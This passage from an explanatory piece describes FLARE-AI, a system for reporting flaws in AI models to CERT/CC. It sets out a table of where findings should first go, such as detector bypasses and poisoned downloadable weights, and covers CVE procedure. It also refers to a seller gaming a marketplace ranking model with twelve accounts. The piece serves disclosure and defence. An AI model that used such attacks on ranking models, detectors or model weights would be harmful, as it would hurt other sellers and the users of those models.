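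In July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating them (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). Experts at CERT/CC review each report and contact the affected companies if necessary. CERT/CC can also issue a CVE or a vulnerability note. Cylance received a note but no CVE.

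FLARE-AI defines a flaw broadly enough to cover attacks on ranking and scoring models. The definition includes violations of explicit or implicit policies on safety, security and other undesirable effects, so someone could have reported the Twitter attack without first proving that it was a security vulnerability.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI for general-purpose AI, where the same flaw often affects several companies' models. It suits ranking and scoring models less well. It suggests recipients based on the affected model's name, but a marketplace's ranking model may have no public name, and the marketplace may be its only user. Sending the report widely could then spread a working attack without reaching anyone else who can fix it. The reviewer should send the report to the operator first and use the description to add details a general form may not request, such as the control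 run, the number of accounts and the effect on other sellers.

Where a finding should go depends on who can act on it:

| Finding | First recipient | Likely public record |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the software around a model | The software's vendor | A CVE |
| A repeatable way past a detector that customers install | The vendor, then CERT/CC if the vendor does not respond | A CERT/CC note, or possibly a CVE |
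| Poisoned weights that other companies can download | The model's publisher | Possibly a CVE |
| False signals on one website | The website's operator | Often none; the operator may dispute a CVE |
| A weakness shared by many models | CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI | A CERT/CC note or a CWE entry |

If a vendor assigns its own CVE identifiers, a reviewer who wants one normally has to ask that vendor first. Under the 2024 rules, if the reported vulnerability is already public and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE Program decides whether the vulnerability exists. If the vulnerability exists, that body has another organization assign the identifier.

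Before making that request, the reviewer of seller D's attack should ask the marketplace operator in writing whether reports from one person's twelve accounts should count as twelve complaints. If the operator says no, it has stated a policy that was only implied before. If it says yes, the reviewer knows the dispute is about the design and can still report the harm to C.
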